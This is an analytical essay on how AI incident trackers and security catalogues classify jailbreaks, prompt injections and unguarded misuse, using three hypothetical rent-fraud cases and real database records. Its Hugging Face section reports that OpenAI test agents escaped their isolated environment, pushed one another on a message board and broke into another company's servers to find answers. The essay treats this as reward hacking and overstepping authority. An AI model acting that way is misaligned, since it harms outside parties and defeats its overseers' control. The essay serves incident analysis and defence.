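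The European Union lists measures that could serve as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and detecting abusive accounts. It considers them adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Even a court with expert witnesses would find it hard to judge whether safeguards meet this standard, and a volunteer coder working from a news story has little hope of doing so. A tracker can more realistically record whether there was a safeguard and whether the user had to get past it.

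The regulation bans people from using an AI system to make such images, whether they get round its safeguards or find a system without adequate ones. The difference between a jailbreak and unguarded misuse therefore matters for judging the provider but not the user. The provider may have done everything reasonable in the first case and nothing in the second.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some incidents involve missing safeguards but no misuse. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cybersecurity tasks and had switched off the filters it uses in its public products. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, which refusals would have hidden.

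The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit weaknesses in pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. It has 898 tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They found ways out of their isolated environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and eventually reached Hugging Face's servers in search of solutions, but their scores did not improve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 unsolved ones.

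In this incident, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Someone classifying incidents who saw "reduced safeguards" in a report of a break-in could easily record it as misuse of a system without safeguards.

The episode does not meet the label's first condition, because nobody used the models for a purpose they knew to be harmful. OpenAI's staff asked the agents to hack only the software in the test. At least one agent noted this limit in its reasoning, writing that its instructions were to exploit the "target, not external HF". OpenAI describes the episode as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI has an interest in saying that no employee ordered a crime, but its account of the agents' reasoning supports that claim, and Cisco reaches a similar view.

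OpenAI had removed some safeguards but kept others, so "unguarded" isn't quite right either. One it kept was an isolated environment that was supposed to prevent the agents from reaching the internet, but the agents got past it. That resembles a jailbreak, except that no user was trying to bypass the safeguard.

When one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Both were OpenAI's agents in the same test, so calling the instruction a prompt injection would wrongly suggest that an outside attacker had targeted OpenAI.

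Cisco instead classifies the break-in under two agent failures in its framework, reward hacking (pursuing the appearance of success) and excessive agency (exceeding the agent's authority). In CSET's terms it was an AI failure, because the agents behaved in a way OpenAI did not expect. It was arguably also a failure of human oversight. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

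The missing safeguards still belong in the record, because stronger ones might have stopped the agents. OpenAI concluded that it needed better protections during testing. A codebook can record the state of the safeguards separately from the mechanism. The entry would then show that the developer had deliberately reduced them, without implying that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. If an employee had told the same models to break in, the safeguards would have been in the same state, but the mechanism would have been unguarded misuse.

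## Whether the labels name flaws or attack techniques

OpenAI's reduced safeguards and its agents' break-in are separate facts, and a record needs a separate entry for each. Security specialists draw a similar line between a flaw, which is a property of a model or product that makes a harmful event possible, and a technique, which is what an attacker does to bring the event about. In the inbox case they form part of a chain:

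1. Flaw: the letting agency's assistant sometimes obeys instructions in incoming mail.
2. Technique: the thief emails it an instruction.
3. Event: the assistant sends tenants the thief's bank details.
4. Harm: a tenant loses €1,200.

An attack can stop partway along the chain. EchoLeak combined a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot with a working technique, but there was no known theft. A technique may also exploit several flaws, each of which may be open to other techniques.

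"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" name techniques, but people often use them to name flaws. They say that a chatbot "has a jailbreak", and one entry title in the OECD's monitor refers to a "jailbreaking vulnerability". "Unguarded misuse" names both a use and a missing control. The thief with the laptop needs no technique beyond asking, and the missing control is a flaw only if somebody should have provided it.

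Recording "prompt injection" as a flaw in an incident implies that some company has a product to repair, while recording it as a technique describes only how somebody attacked.

### How conventional security separates them

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps separate lists of flaws and attack techniques. Its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes kinds of flaw that recur in many products. Its Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives a number to each known flaw in a particular product. ATT&CK lists what attackers do, such as stealing passwords. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to report attacks on AI systems, explains that a weakness in CWE can lead to a flaw in CVE, and that attackers may use ATT&CK techniques to exploit both.

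A flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, appears on more than one list. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a report or task that only some users may read.

| Link in the chain | Where specialists record it | The GitLab case |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | CWE | CWE-1427, on input used for prompting language models |
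| Particular flaw | CVE | CVE-2024-3303, in several versions of GitLab |
| Technique | ATT&CK, or ATLAS for attacks on AI | Prompt injection |
| Event and harm | An incident tracker | The flaw record mentions no victim |

Security specialists also name flaws after attacks. For example, the parent category of CWE-1427 has a technical title that ends with "Command Injection" in brackets. This causes little confusion, because anyone who cites a CWE number is referring to a flaw.

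A list of techniques can describe misuse in detail without mentioning safeguards. Anthropic matched the misuse it had observed of its models to ATT&CK and counted 13,873 actions involving 482 techniques. A count like this helps predict what attackers will try, but doesn't show how many of them needed a jailbreak. ATT&CK's coverage of AI is still growing, and the October 2026 release added techniques that target or use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

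### The CWE entry on prompting

CWE has had an entry for language models since November 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1427* names a flaw in how products build prompts from outside data, which leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE also lists "prompt injection" in the entry, as an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, whether the attacker exploits this weakness or another.

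MITRE also warns people who assign CWE-1427 that a jailbreak may have a different root cause. An indirect prompt injection may too, if the real mistake was building prompts from untrustworthy third-party sources. The entry therefore best fits the website case, in which a tenant typed an instruction that overrode the developer's. Filing every jailbreak and prompt injection under CWE-1427 would mean using the code for a flaw as the name of an attack technique.

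MITRE itself is inconsistent about this. In D3FEND, its catalogue of defences, the entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists "prompt injection" as a synonym for the weakness and links no attack technique to it.

One of MITRE's examples is a program that asks for two CWE numbers and has a chatbot explain the difference between them. An attacker adds an instruction after the second number, and the chatbot starts talking like a pirate. The developer can fix this completely by accepting only correctly formatted numbers. The attack on the letting agency's assistant uses the same technique, but the agency has no fix that is as simple and complete, because its assistant has to read whatever people write. MITRE rates this kind of input checking as highly effective, which is too optimistic for an email assistant.

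GCVE lists only 19 vulnerability records that cite CWE-1427, the latest from August 2026. This isn't a count of prompt injections, because one flaw can lead to many attacks or none, and companies don't give every flaw a CVE number. OpenAI (2025), for instance, generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs.

### The ATLAS entries

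MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attack techniques for AI systems. Its 2026 edition defines prompt injection as crafting malicious prompts that cause a language model to act in unintended ways. Like NIST, it separates direct from indirect injection, but it adds a third kind, triggered injection, in which a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the attacker's prompt.

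The same edition defines a jailbreak as getting a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails and produce what it should withhold. The attacker may do this with prompts, or by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its safety mechanisms. If someone retrains a downloaded model until it stops refusing, MITRE counts that as a jailbreak, though a definition limited to inputs would not. A tracker that adopted the ATLAS entry would therefore record a jailbreak in some cases that otherwise count only as unguarded misuse.

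The chatbot case fits two ATLAS entries, because MITRE says attackers may use direct injection to generate harmful content. The inbox case is an indirect injection, and arguably a triggered one, followed by AI Agent Tool Invocation. The closest entry for the laptop case is Generate Deepfakes, which covers text as well as images and sound. That entry mentions both ordinary open-source models and tools built for crime, so labeling the case with it wouldn't show whether there was a safeguard.

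ATLAS also lists Financial Harm as a technique, and all three cases would qualify. But losing €1,200 is a result of what the thief did rather than a mechanism. A tracker can borrow definitions from ATLAS, but it can't assume that every technique it lists is a mechanism.

MITRE also grades the maturity of each technique. It calls jailbreaks and direct injection "realized" but indirect injection only "demonstrated". The grade for indirect injection looks out of date if the published account of the Cline attack is right.

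### The argument that a jailbreak reveals a flaw in the model

Calling a technique a technique doesn't rule out a flaw behind it. The argument that a successful jailbreak shows a flaw in the model runs as follows:

1. The developer promised that the model would refuse a certain kind of request.
2. A user disguised such a request, and the model complied.
3. A better model would have refused it.
4. The model therefore has a flaw.

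In the chatbot case, the logs would show whether the model complied. The comparison by Timm and colleagues is good evidence that some systems resist attacks that work on others.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A better model might still have refused a particular request, but a successful jailbreak can't be enough to show a defect, because every model would then count as defective. How much effort the user needed is a better guide to whether the model was flawed.

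The claim that a jailbreak shows a broken promise is weaker. Anthropic has said that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A company that promises only strong resistance hasn't broken that promise if an expert jailbreaks the model after days of work, though it may have if a customer can do so by repeating a request.

Even if there is a flaw, it may not be in the model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a better filter, which a US government testing centre confirmed blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Because this remedy was in the service around the model, the argument supports the broader conclusion that the system as a whole had a flaw.

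On this view, the developer, who set the limit and is best placed to enforce it, bears much of the responsibility, though the thief is still responsible for the fraud.

### Harm that depends on context

A different objection is that a model often can't know whether a request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, with phishing emails as their main example. Such an email may tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text could come from any colleague, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. Blocking all such emails would also block ordinary ones, a trade-off that Hoffmann also describes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

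This argument is persuasive for the thief who asked for a polite letter about new bank details and left the account number blank. The letter was normal, and a better model would have written it too. The argument is much less persuasive for the chatbot case, because the thief asked for a message to trick tenants, which gave the model the context it needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay's argument to misuse that doesn't breach the model's safety training. They call jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and treat prompt injection as a separate problem. Citing the essay to show that jailbreaks reveal no flaw goes beyond its argument.

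They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They first put intimate images made without consent in the same group, then changed their minds because a model can't detect whether the person shown has agreed. But they added that a developer can reasonably refuse to generate any nudes, though it could hardly justify refusing to write any emails. This suggests judging whether a missing safeguard is a flaw by how much the safeguard would hinder legitimate users. By that test, Grok's lack of a safeguard against undressing people in photographs was a flaw, since refusing would have hindered legitimate users very little.

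Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Cullen is right, but the original essay makes exceptions, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

More recent evidence partly supports both positions. Fable 5's safeguards withstood the attacks in the July 2026 tests, so developers can enforce some distinctions between harmful and legitimate requests. But the safeguards also block harmless work. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks for an article, the service switched to a less capable model.

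If harm depends on context, responsibility is harder to assign. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because that would make liability simple, since a company would be liable only if its model's guarantees failed. They propose that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. A host can look at hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it context that a single request lacks. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign this way. Nobody can monitor the thief's laptop, so in that case the responsibility falls on banks, email providers and the tenant herself.

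### Flaws in a product's permissions

In the inbox case, the tenant might still have her rent money if the assistant had been able to draft notices but not send them, though the model would have been just as easy to fool.

In CWE-1427, MITRE similarly describes the weakness's consequences as "entirely contextual". GCVE lists an August 2026 flaw in the consent check on a tool for running commands in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. Prompt injection could bypass the check.

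NVIDIA, a chip company that also publishes AI models, takes this view further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which argues for recording flaws in the software around a model. NVIDIA writes that a model is "behaving as expected" when an attack extracts its training data, and that the remedies belong at the system level. This is a sensible way to decide who should issue a software update, but it doesn't show that the model is sound. A model can behave as its makers expect and still be bad at something its users need, such as distinguishing an email's contents from an instruction.

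A defender of the model-flaw view can add that permissions make an assistant useful. An agency that has to approve every message may see little reason to have one. In the inbox case, either a more resistant model or tighter permissions would have prevented the theft. There is no good way to single out one flaw, so a coder should record both the model's weakness and the loose permissions. The company that trained the model and whoever connected it to the mailbox then share responsibility.

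### What companies accept as a flaw

Companies' rules for reporting security problems show what they treat as a flaw in practice. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) looked for such rules at 264 companies that make AI products. It found no reporting channel at 96, and only 48 had policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

| Type of problem | Share of policies that accept reports |
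|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

The percentages can't apply to all 264 companies, because most of their policies don't discuss AI. Companies whose policies do discuss it are much more willing to accept prompt injection than jailbreaking as a security flaw.

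That may be because a prompt injection often does something security teams already recognise, such as leaking a customer's data, while jailbreaks more often produce forbidden text. A company may also exclude jailbreaks because it expects too many reports or has no lasting fix, so the exclusion isn't evidence that there is no flaw. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers but still calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report them through another channel.

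Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or unsafe content, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. A tracker that recorded incidents only after companies acknowledged a flaw would miss many of the events it is meant to cover.

Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks treats them more like ordinary software vulnerabilities. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. But two of Anthropic's four criteria, how easily someone can find the jailbreak and how easily they can turn it into an attack, mostly describe the technique. Another, the capability a jailbreak adds, depends on what other tools can already do. When Anthropic tested the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, several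 weaker models could reproduce its results. A jailbreak's score could therefore fall because a rival released a better model, even if the jailbroken model hadn't changed.

### Two proposals for recording more of the chain

Bieringer and colleagues propose a form with more than 25 questions for reporting security incidents that involve AI. They began by asking twelve industry experts what such a form should contain. Several of its fields correspond to links in the chain:

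- Root cause: the design choice or property of the system that made the attack possible.
- Attack type: the technique.
- Materialisation status: whether testers found the problem or an attacker exploited it.
- Security measures: which ones were in place, and whether and how the attacker got round them.
- Resulting harm: for example, injury or financial loss.

Other fields cover the attacker's intent, who had access to what, and whether the attack targeted only the model. A coder could use the materialisation field to exclude demonstrations from an incident count, and the security field to tell whether a safeguard was defeated or missing.

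Three members of the team tried a draft of the form on incidents from existing databases. They report that their answers were mostly consistent, but that they disagreed over the type of harm and whether an incident could affect other systems. They don't give a measure of agreement, and people who designed a form will probably apply it more consistently than other people would.

The form's scope is a bigger problem for a general tracker. It covers attacks on AI systems but not the use of AI to attack others, so it excludes the laptop case. The inbox case is an attack on an AI system, but the team says its form doesn't yet handle agents. The chatbot case is borderline, because the thief manipulates the chatbot to defraud someone else.

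*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term "cognitive" only describes behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think like people.

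A prompt injection usually involves more than one group of factors. The malicious text is a contextual factor, poor screening of incoming text is a system factor, and the agent may also misread the text as a request from its user. A coder can therefore record several causes without choosing a single flaw. But the framework has no field for the attacker's intent, so a tracker would need to add one.

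Investigators also need evidence about each cause. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record everything that goes into and comes out of an agent, along with its written reasoning, its tool use, and changes to the system. The written reasoning can provide evidence about all three groups of causes, although it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Public databases seldom include any of this information. When Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instruction for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Better training might address either failure, but it would have to teach something different for each.

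The logs may not be kept long enough to help explain an incident. At the time of the study, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It also allowed some customers to have nothing stored. If a tracker learns of an incident from a newspaper three months later, the logs may already be gone.

### The three cases under both readings

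A coder can classify the thefts by technique or by flaw, and the results differ most for the laptop.

| Case | Read as a technique | Read as a flaw | Who could fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Jailbreak | Safeguards that miss a disguised request for fraud | The chatbot company |
| Inbox | Prompt injection | A model that obeys some instructions in mail, and permission to send notices without approval | The model's developer, and whoever set up the assistant |
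| Laptop | None, since the thief asked plainly | No refusal training, if the developer should have provided it | The developer, before release |

If the labels name attack techniques, the list needs both "none" and "unknown". Otherwise, a blank could mean either that the thief needed no trick or that the coder couldn't find out. If the labels name flaws, coders need to be able to choose more than one, because a single label would explain only half of the inbox case.

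The argument from broken promises would penalise the company that tried to prevent fraud. The chatbot company trained its model to refuse fraud, so the model's failure to refuse counts as a flaw. The developer of the laptop model promised nothing, so by the same argument its model has no flaw.

Replacing "promised" with "should have provided" avoids that result but requires a judgement about what developers owe the public. The EU has made that judgement for AI-generated intimate images by requiring adequate safeguards. For a fraudulent letter about rent, a coder would have to make the judgement alone, probably from a short news story. The coder can more easily record that the model had no refusal training and that the thief asked plainly, and leave readers to decide whether the developer was at fault.

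## How existing trackers code the three

The label sets that AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD use have no fields for who instructed a system, how the instruction reached it, or whether a safeguard was in place. A coder can mention in a description or comment that the laptop model had no refusal training and that the thief asked it plainly, but readers can't filter or count incidents by those details.

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) fill in a few basic fields for every incident. The database also uses three taxonomies, according to its *List of taxonomies*: CSETv1, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF); and a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks collected from published sources. Many incidents have labels from only one taxonomy.

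### AIID's basic fields

Each AIID record names the alleged developer of the AI system, its deployer, the people or institutions harmed, and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor define the deployer broadly enough to include an attacker who deliberately uses a system. In the laptop case, the deployer is the thief, and in the chatbot case, an editor could list both the thief and the chatbot company. In the inbox case, however, the letting agency deployed the assistant and the thief never had access to it, so an editor would have to stretch the meaning of "deployer" to name him.

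Atherton and McGregor also suggest three "lenses" for thinking about incidents. Misuse means someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm. Failure means a system does something harmful that its task didn't call for. Security covers attackers who exploit a vulnerability or an unsafe permission, for example by manipulating a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. These lenses nearly separate the laptop case from the inbox case, but the guide treats them as overlapping aids to analysis, and editors don't record which one applies.

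Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind AIID, proposed a rule in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop: "Misuse maps to security in the presence of guardrails". By this rule, the laptop case is misuse, while the chatbot case is also a security incident because the thief had to get past a guardrail.

Another slide words the rule differently, calling a request a security incident if a hosted model is "not supposed to service" it. X officially prohibited illegal images, but most users got them from Grok by asking plainly. Those requests are security incidents under this wording because of X's prohibition, but misuse under the wording about guardrails. The wording about guardrails is better for a codebook, since a written rule alone isn't a safeguard.

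### CSETv1

CSETv1 is mainly a taxonomy of harm. Paeth and colleagues explain that it separates tangible harms, such as financial loss, from intangible ones, and harms that have occurred from harms that might occur. Other fields record details such as the sector where the system was deployed. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators classified each incident independently and colleagues reviewed their work.

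This careful process was slow. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Coding the three thefts with the taxonomy would record the same financial loss for each, accurately and in detail. Hoffmann's six mechanisms came from a separate analysis of annotated incidents, not from a field in CSETv1.

### Goals, Methods, and Failures

GMF is the only one of AIID's three taxonomies that asks for a technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it for news reports that seldom explain why a system failed. An annotator works in four steps:

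1. Label the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports usually make clear.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, to see which technologies and failures other annotators found.
3. Combine that history with technical knowledge to infer how this system worked and why it failed.
4. Mark each label "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, and attach the passage that supports it.

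In the paper's example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The news report mentions that Arabic has many dialects and is hard for machines to translate. An annotator can infer from this and similar incidents that the system had too little training data, although nobody outside Facebook had inspected the data.

Distinguishing "known" from "potential" would help anyone coding mechanisms. If a well-defended chatbot wrote a fraudulent letter for a thief, a coder could record "jailbreak" as potential and give the reason. Pittaras and McGregor found that labels on roughly the first 12% of the database were split about evenly between the two levels of confidence, so annotators evidently needed both.

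GMF's labels, though, describe faults in technology and record little about what an attacker did. In July 2026, the most common known failures on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page were Generalization Failure (68 incidents), Unsafe Exposure or Access (47) and Lack of Transparency (42). The list of labels is open, so annotators could add ones for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The 47 incidents coded "Unsafe Exposure or Access" can't serve as a count of prompt injections. The label could cover prompt injection against an assistant that reads strangers' emails, but it could also describe a chatbot that anyone can use or a model that anyone can download. Only 18 incidents have "Chatbot" as a known goal, so at least 29 of the 47 aren't known to involve a chatbot.

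"Generalization Failure" fits the chatbot case if mismatched generalisation explains why the refusal training failed. But an annotator could give the same label to a self-driving car that misjudges an unfamiliar junction, so the label doesn't show that anyone attacked the system. In the laptop case there may be no technical failure to record, because the model did what its developer trained it to do.

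### The MIT scheme

The MIT scheme covers far more incidents than CSETv1 does. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed labels for 988 of them in July 2026, in five fields:

- Risk domain, one of seven broad subjects, such as "Malicious Actors & Misuse".
- Risk subdomain, one of 23 narrower subjects.
- Entity, meaning whether the source presents an AI, a human or something else as the main cause.
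- Intent, meaning whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing, meaning before or after deployment.

All three thefts fit subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", whose definition includes impersonating someone for illegitimate financial benefit. In each case, a human intended the harm and the system was already in use. A classifier could therefore correctly give all three the same labels in every field.

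The scheme's subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", covers manipulation that causes "unsafe outputs or behavior", which describes both the chatbot case and the inbox case. This label would separate jailbreaks and prompt injections from the laptop case, but not from each other. However, the classifying software has to choose one subdomain per incident, so it can code an attack used for fraud as 2.2 or as 4.3 (fraud), but not both.

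A jailbreak could also fit subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", because it covers systems that perform unreliably under varying conditions. The chatbot case therefore has three defensible labels, each in a different domain.

The Entity field can also mislead, because an incident coded "AI" may still have involved a human attacker. In July 2026, 416 incidents had the label "Intentional", but only 281 had "Human" as the main cause and eight had "Other", so at least 127 intentional incidents must have had "AI" as the main cause.

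### AIAAIC and the OECD framework

The AIAAIC columns closest to a mechanism are those for a system's purpose and for the general "issues" an incident raises. An issue such as security could cover both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, so a reader couldn't tell from it which had occurred.

The OECD's common reporting framework is a list of 29 pieces of information that governments and trackers could all collect about an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains how the OECD chose them. The OECD began with 88 candidates from four existing systems, including AIID and its own monitor. It kept the 10 that appeared in at least three systems and added 19 for other important details. This method favours information that trackers already collect, so it was unlikely to produce a new field for safeguards.

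Seven of the 29 are compulsory. One covers how the AI system relates to the incident, and a person filing a report can select several answers. The system may have caused the harm directly, contributed to it, or missed a problem it should have caught. People may have made a mistake in building, operating or using it. A single answer covers both relying on it too heavily and misusing it on purpose. The remaining answers are for breaches of the law and anything else.

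Combining overreliance and intentional misuse in one answer is a poor choice. The answer would cover both a doctor who accepts an AI tool's mistaken advice and a thief who uses a model for fraud, so readers could learn little about either problem from a count. The framework's annex describes the two separately, and a tracker could easily split them.

The laptop case fits the annex's description of misuse, in which the system "may function as intended". The chatbot case is also misuse, but someone could add "direct cause", which covers erroneous outputs. "Direct cause" fits the inbox case best, and misuse also applies if the thief counts as someone who used the assistant. The answers could separate the cases if everyone chose them the same way, but the framework has no rule to ensure that.

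Several optional fields could hold better evidence. One records whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way, and how. Another covers usage rights, including whether the system is open source, which would be a useful clue in the laptop case. A third is for steps to reproduce the incident. For a jailbreak, those steps might include the working prompt, so a tracker would need to keep them confidential.

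The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, but the framework doesn't use that distinction. One entry in the monitor describes three weaknesses in software that connects AI assistants to Git, a system for managing code. The weaknesses let attackers use prompt injection to run code or delete files. The explanation in the OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git MCP Server Enable Code Execution* (2026) refers to a "malfunction". The chatbot and laptop cases look more like "use". If the framework recorded whether harm came from development, use or malfunction, it would include a rough version of mechanism.

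The table gives the likeliest labels for each theft, though a coder could defend others.

| Label set | Chatbot case | Inbox case | Laptop case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID's basic fields | Thief and chatbot company as deployers | Letting agency as deployer | Thief as deployer |
| CSETv1 | Financial loss | Financial loss | Financial loss |
| GMF | Generalization Failure | Unsafe Exposure or Access | Possibly no failure |
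| MIT | Fraud, or security attack | Fraud, or security attack | Fraud |
| OECD framework | Misuse, perhaps also direct cause | Direct cause, perhaps also misuse | Misuse |

### Three AIID records

Software has applied the MIT scheme to existing records of real events in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Incident 420 covers the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users found that they could easily get round its filters. The 11 attached reports describe racist outputs, bomb-making instructions and sexual content involving children. Incident 1238 covers a 2025 NBC News investigation in which reporters used a publicly documented jailbreak to get instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from four OpenAI models.

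The AI Incident Database records the hijacked recruitment bot from 2022 as *Incident 352* and describes it in the title as a case of prompt injection.

| | Incident 420 | Incident 1238 | Incident 352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Users bypassed ChatGPT's filters | Reporters jailbroke OpenAI models | Users hijacked a Twitter bot |
| Subdomain | 1.2, exposure to toxic content | 4.2, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks |
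| Main cause | AI | AI | Human |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | Intentional |

In all three incidents, people typed text that got a chatbot to do something its developer or operator didn't want. Yet the records are in three different domains. Someone who looked for jailbreaks under security attacks would miss Incident 420 and Incident 1238. Searching the descriptions for "jailbreak" would also miss Incident 420, because its description mentions only "prompt injection", although one of the attached articles uses the word "jailbreaking".

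In both records, the software assigned a subdomain that accurately describes the output. MIT's definition of toxic content includes hate speech, advice on illegal acts and child sexual abuse material, which matches what ChatGPT's users obtained. Subdomain 4.2 covers the use of AI to develop weapons, and NBC's test was about weapons.

Trackers have good reasons to code by outcome. The outcome is usually clearer than the mechanism in news reports. An official responsible for biological weapons may also want every related incident in one place, whether a user jailbroke a model or downloaded one without safeguards. The problem arises when a tracker makes coders choose between outcome and mechanism. Li and colleagues avoid this by recording the two in separate columns.

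Naming AI as the main cause in Incidents 420 and 1238 is also defensible. MIT's definitions attribute a risk to AI when it arises from the system's own actions, "such as generating harmful content", and to humans when it comes from "improper use of AI systems". A jailbreak involves both, so either choice is consistent with the definitions.

"Unintentional" describes OpenAI, which didn't want its models to give these answers, better than it describes the users, who were trying to get them. MIT defines intent by whether an outcome was expected "from pursuing a goal", but doesn't specify whose goal. So Incident 1238 has one label for malicious actors and another for unintentional harm, although the people involved were journalists testing a safeguard.

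Incident 420's labels are hardest to defend when compared with Incident 352's. If the pranksters' intentions count in Incident 352, the intentions of ChatGPT's users should count in Incident 420. The labels may differ because the pranksters wanted to embarrass the bot, while many of ChatGPT's early users were testing it. The wording of the titles may also have mattered, since Incident 352's has "Hijacked" and "Attacks" while Incident 420's has "Bypassed" and "with Ease". A language model could easily be influenced by that contrast, but three records are too few to show that it was.

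The Japanese version of the record, *インシデント 420* in the AI Incident Database, still had the same labels in September 2026. A consistent rule would be to code the intent of the person who supplied the instruction. All three incidents would then be coded as intentional, and a separate field could record that the developer didn't intend the result.

### How reliable the machine labels are

AIID marks the MIT labels on all three records as "Machine-Classified". According to Mylius, the software that assigns them writes a short justification for every decision, so a reader who doubts a label can check the reasoning. Early spot checks suggested that its ratings of harm severity differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The checks don't show how often the software gets the cause wrong.

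In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 pilot, the best model matched the human level of agreement, but consistency varied by model. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, the most consistent model gave the same labels 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent did so 69% of the time.

High agreement with human reviewers wouldn't solve the problem in Incidents 420 and 1238, because careful reviewers following MIT's definitions might well choose the same subdomains as the software. If they did, a classifier that matched them more closely would omit the mechanism more consistently.

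The MIT team has suggested that the software score how relevant every category is to an incident, instead of choosing one. This would help with Incident 420, which might then score highly for both toxic content and security attacks. The three thefts would still be hard to tell apart, because subdomain 2.2 combines jailbreaks with prompt injections. A low score there could also mean either that no attack was needed or that the report didn't mention one.

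### Why the counts differ

AIID's counts under the MIT scheme have changed since 2025. An earlier copy of its *MIT* page dates from either 3 March or 17 November of that year. The separate MIT AI Incident Tracker uses its own software to apply the same scheme to AIID's incidents, and its undated *Risk Classification Overview* gives a third set of figures. The "about" figures in the table are calculated from the overview's percentages.

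| | AIID, 2025 | AIID, July 2026 | MIT tracker's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 4, malicious actors and misuse | 157 | 283 | 426 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation (part of domain 4) | 105 | 193 | 329 |
| Domain 7, system safety, failures and limitations | 270 | 261 | about 270 |
| All labelled incidents | at least 789 | 988 | about 1,200 |

#### Changes within AIID

New incidents probably explain most of the rise in domain 4. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the tracker's overview attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors. When editors add such incidents to an older collection, domain 4 grows even if no existing label changes.

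New incidents can't explain the fall in domain 7, so at least nine existing incidents must have lost that label. Editors may have merged or removed a few records, but relabelling seems more likely. The main subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, went from 252 incidents to 253, while the rest of domain 7 fell from 18 to 8. Those smaller subdomains cover subjects such as AI pursuing its own goals and lack of transparency, and it would be odd for editors to delete so many of their incidents.

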